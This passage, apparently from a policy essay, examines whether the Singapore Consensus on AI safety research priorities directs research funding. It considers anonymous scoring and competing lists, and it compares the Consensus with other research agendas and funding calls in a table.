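Anonymous scoring would avoid much of the problem, and no company would have to put its name to the result. More than 100 people attended the 2026 meeting, and the main report has 21 topics at its most detailed level. If everyone had answered the survey's two questions about every topic, each person would have given 42 answers, and each topic would have had more than 100 importance ratings instead of the survey's three to 16. Specialists who give high ratings would also have distorted the order less, because everyone would have rated the same topics.

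The organisers could then have published the disagreements along with the averages. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the International AI Safety Report, had 75 expert contributors and set out to describe the state of scientific consensus "or lack thereof". Experts will evidently contribute to a document that reports where they differ. A topic that half the experts rate five and half rate one is a very different prospect for a funder from one that everybody rates three, although the average is the same.

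Another option is to produce several lists instead of one. Oppenheimer and his co-authors, quoted in Grist, suggested short, focused reports by smaller groups, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts". For AI, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a similar recommendation by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who favour several complementary reports with different contributors because states have different priorities. If a Chinese team and an American team ranked topics separately, those near the top of both lists would be good candidates for joint work. But separate lists would do less to show that rivals can agree, which was one of the main reasons for meeting in Singapore.

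The three broad priorities in the 2026 edition partly answer this objection, but people have had little time to act on them since July.

### Common ground, respectability and continued meetings

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) disputes the objection's assumption that anything rivals can all accept must be trivial. Some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and others consider it an important but normal technology, yet both groups can want better ways to measure what AI does. People who disagree about a risk can also agree on how to investigate it. For example, they can agree that evaluators should judge the openness of a model by its "marginal" risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists.

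The AI safety institutes' joint tests support this reply, because measurement is the kind of uncontroversial subject that no participant would veto, and the institutes learned useful things about it. However, the tests did not bring rivals together.

A broad list might also make a neglected topic respectable. The best example is the 2015 letter, which Musk gave as the reason for his gift, but it raised the standing of the whole field and did little to raise one safety topic above another. A list that names nearly every topic cannot do much to raise any one of them, because inclusion barely distinguishes a topic from the others. The Consensus could still help a researcher in a university or country where nobody has yet funded AI safety, but there seems to be no documented case of this.

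IMDA officials make a different claim in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, that the Consensus gives countries a "common language". *Whose Safety?* provides some evidence for this, since it used the 2025 edition to help define its categories. But the first edition evidently did not fully establish one. AI Safety Connect's *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop* describes a closed-door event, held with IMDA, to engage experts from "eastern and western" AI companies and universities. The event was meant to build a shared vocabulary and trust before the second edition. Common terms may make joint projects easier to plan, but they would not have fixed the institutes' difficulties in their pilot, which came from differences in code.

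The best-supported reply is that the process keeps rivals talking. All the original planners returned in 2026, and more Chinese organisations took part. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) called scientific consensus-building a particularly promising way for such institutes to cooperate. A narrower list with stricter demands might have ended these meetings after one year. If a serious accident happens, it could matter a great deal that researchers in Beijing and California already know each other. But the meetings would provide this benefit even if nobody ever chose a research topic from the list.

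### How the cases compare

If the lack of a ranking were the main problem, ranked lists should have changed research more than unranked ones. The table compares the lists and agendas discussed so far.

| List or agenda | Money | Precision | Addressee | Ranking | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | None | Dozens of topics | Governments, companies, researchers | None | Citations, but no documented change in funding |
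| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | None | Long list and three broad priorities | The same, with a note for policymakers | Partial | Too early to tell |
| Research priorities letter and paper, 2015 | $10 million from a signatory | Example topics | AI researchers | None | 37 grants, nine of them promising and probably new work |
| Request for a third of budgets, 2023 | None | One number, no deadline | AI developers and governments | None | Companies probably still well short |
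| Institutes' mission statement, 2024 | Members' staff time | Four kinds of activity | The institutes | None | Joint tests, chosen mostly for other reasons |
| Institutes' agenda on AI-generated content, 2024 | Over $11 million pledged | One subject | Governments and philanthropies | None | One known call for proposals and no joint test |
| Institutes' open questions, 2026 | Members' staff time | Five questions | The institutes | None | Three published answers |
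| International AI Safety Report as Canada's roadmap | C$27 million | Broad assessment | Canadian programme directors | None | Grants close to existing Canadian plans |
| British institute's agenda, 2025 | Its own budget | Detailed plans | Its own staff | Selection criteria | Progress on several plans within the year |
| Open Philanthropy's call, 2025 | About $40 million | 21 research areas | Applicants | Funder's selection | Not measured |
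| Alignment Project | £27 million | Questions sorted by discipline | Experts in many fields | Funder's selection | 60 projects, some led by people from other fields |
| Schmidt Sciences' call, 2026 | Up to $5 million or more per project | Three aims and nine exclusions | Applicants | Funder's selection | Too early to tell |
| Childhood cancer priorities | None | 23 questions | Funders and researchers | Top ten | 18 received money, but the sixth-ranked got none |
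| Child mortality priorities (CHNRI) | None | Scored research ideas | Funders | Full scores | Funders strongly preferred a few; effect on grants unmeasured |
| Children's emergency network, 2015 | The network's own studies | List based on member surveys | Its own hospitals | Members' choice | Studies on most of the priorities |

Ranking does not distinguish the agendas that succeeded from those that failed. The childhood cancer list ranked its top ten questions, but funders gave nothing to the sixth. The 2015 paper had no ranking and led to new work. Precision doesn't distinguish them either, since the most precise request in the table, for a third of research budgets, has had the least visible effect.

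The clearest results came where the people who wrote or endorsed a list could also pay for the work or do it themselves. The emergency network ran its own studies, the British institute assigned its own staff, and a signatory financed the 2015 grants. This may exaggerate the lists' effect, because organisations with money usually write down what they already want to fund. Still, it suggests that adding a ranking to the Singapore Consensus would not have been enough to direct research unless somebody with a budget had agreed to use it.

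A body without money or legal power can have influence if others rely on its work when making decisions. Since 1955 a United Nations committee has assessed the effects of radiation without setting standards. Velasco and colleagues report that regulators such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings to shape their own standards. No funder or institute regularly uses the Singapore Consensus in this way.

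In the 2015 case, scientists' agreement that the subject mattered helped bring in the money, but reviewers decided which projects got it. The objection is right that a broad, unranked list doesn't direct research, but such a list may still increase the amount of safety research.

None of the AI safety cases combines a published ranking by outside experts with money reserved for its top entries. The nearest equivalent is the British funding call for health studies based on James Lind Alliance priorities. An AI safety funder could try this cheaply by reserving part of one call for the highest-scoring topics in a survey and checking whether applicants had worked on those topics before.
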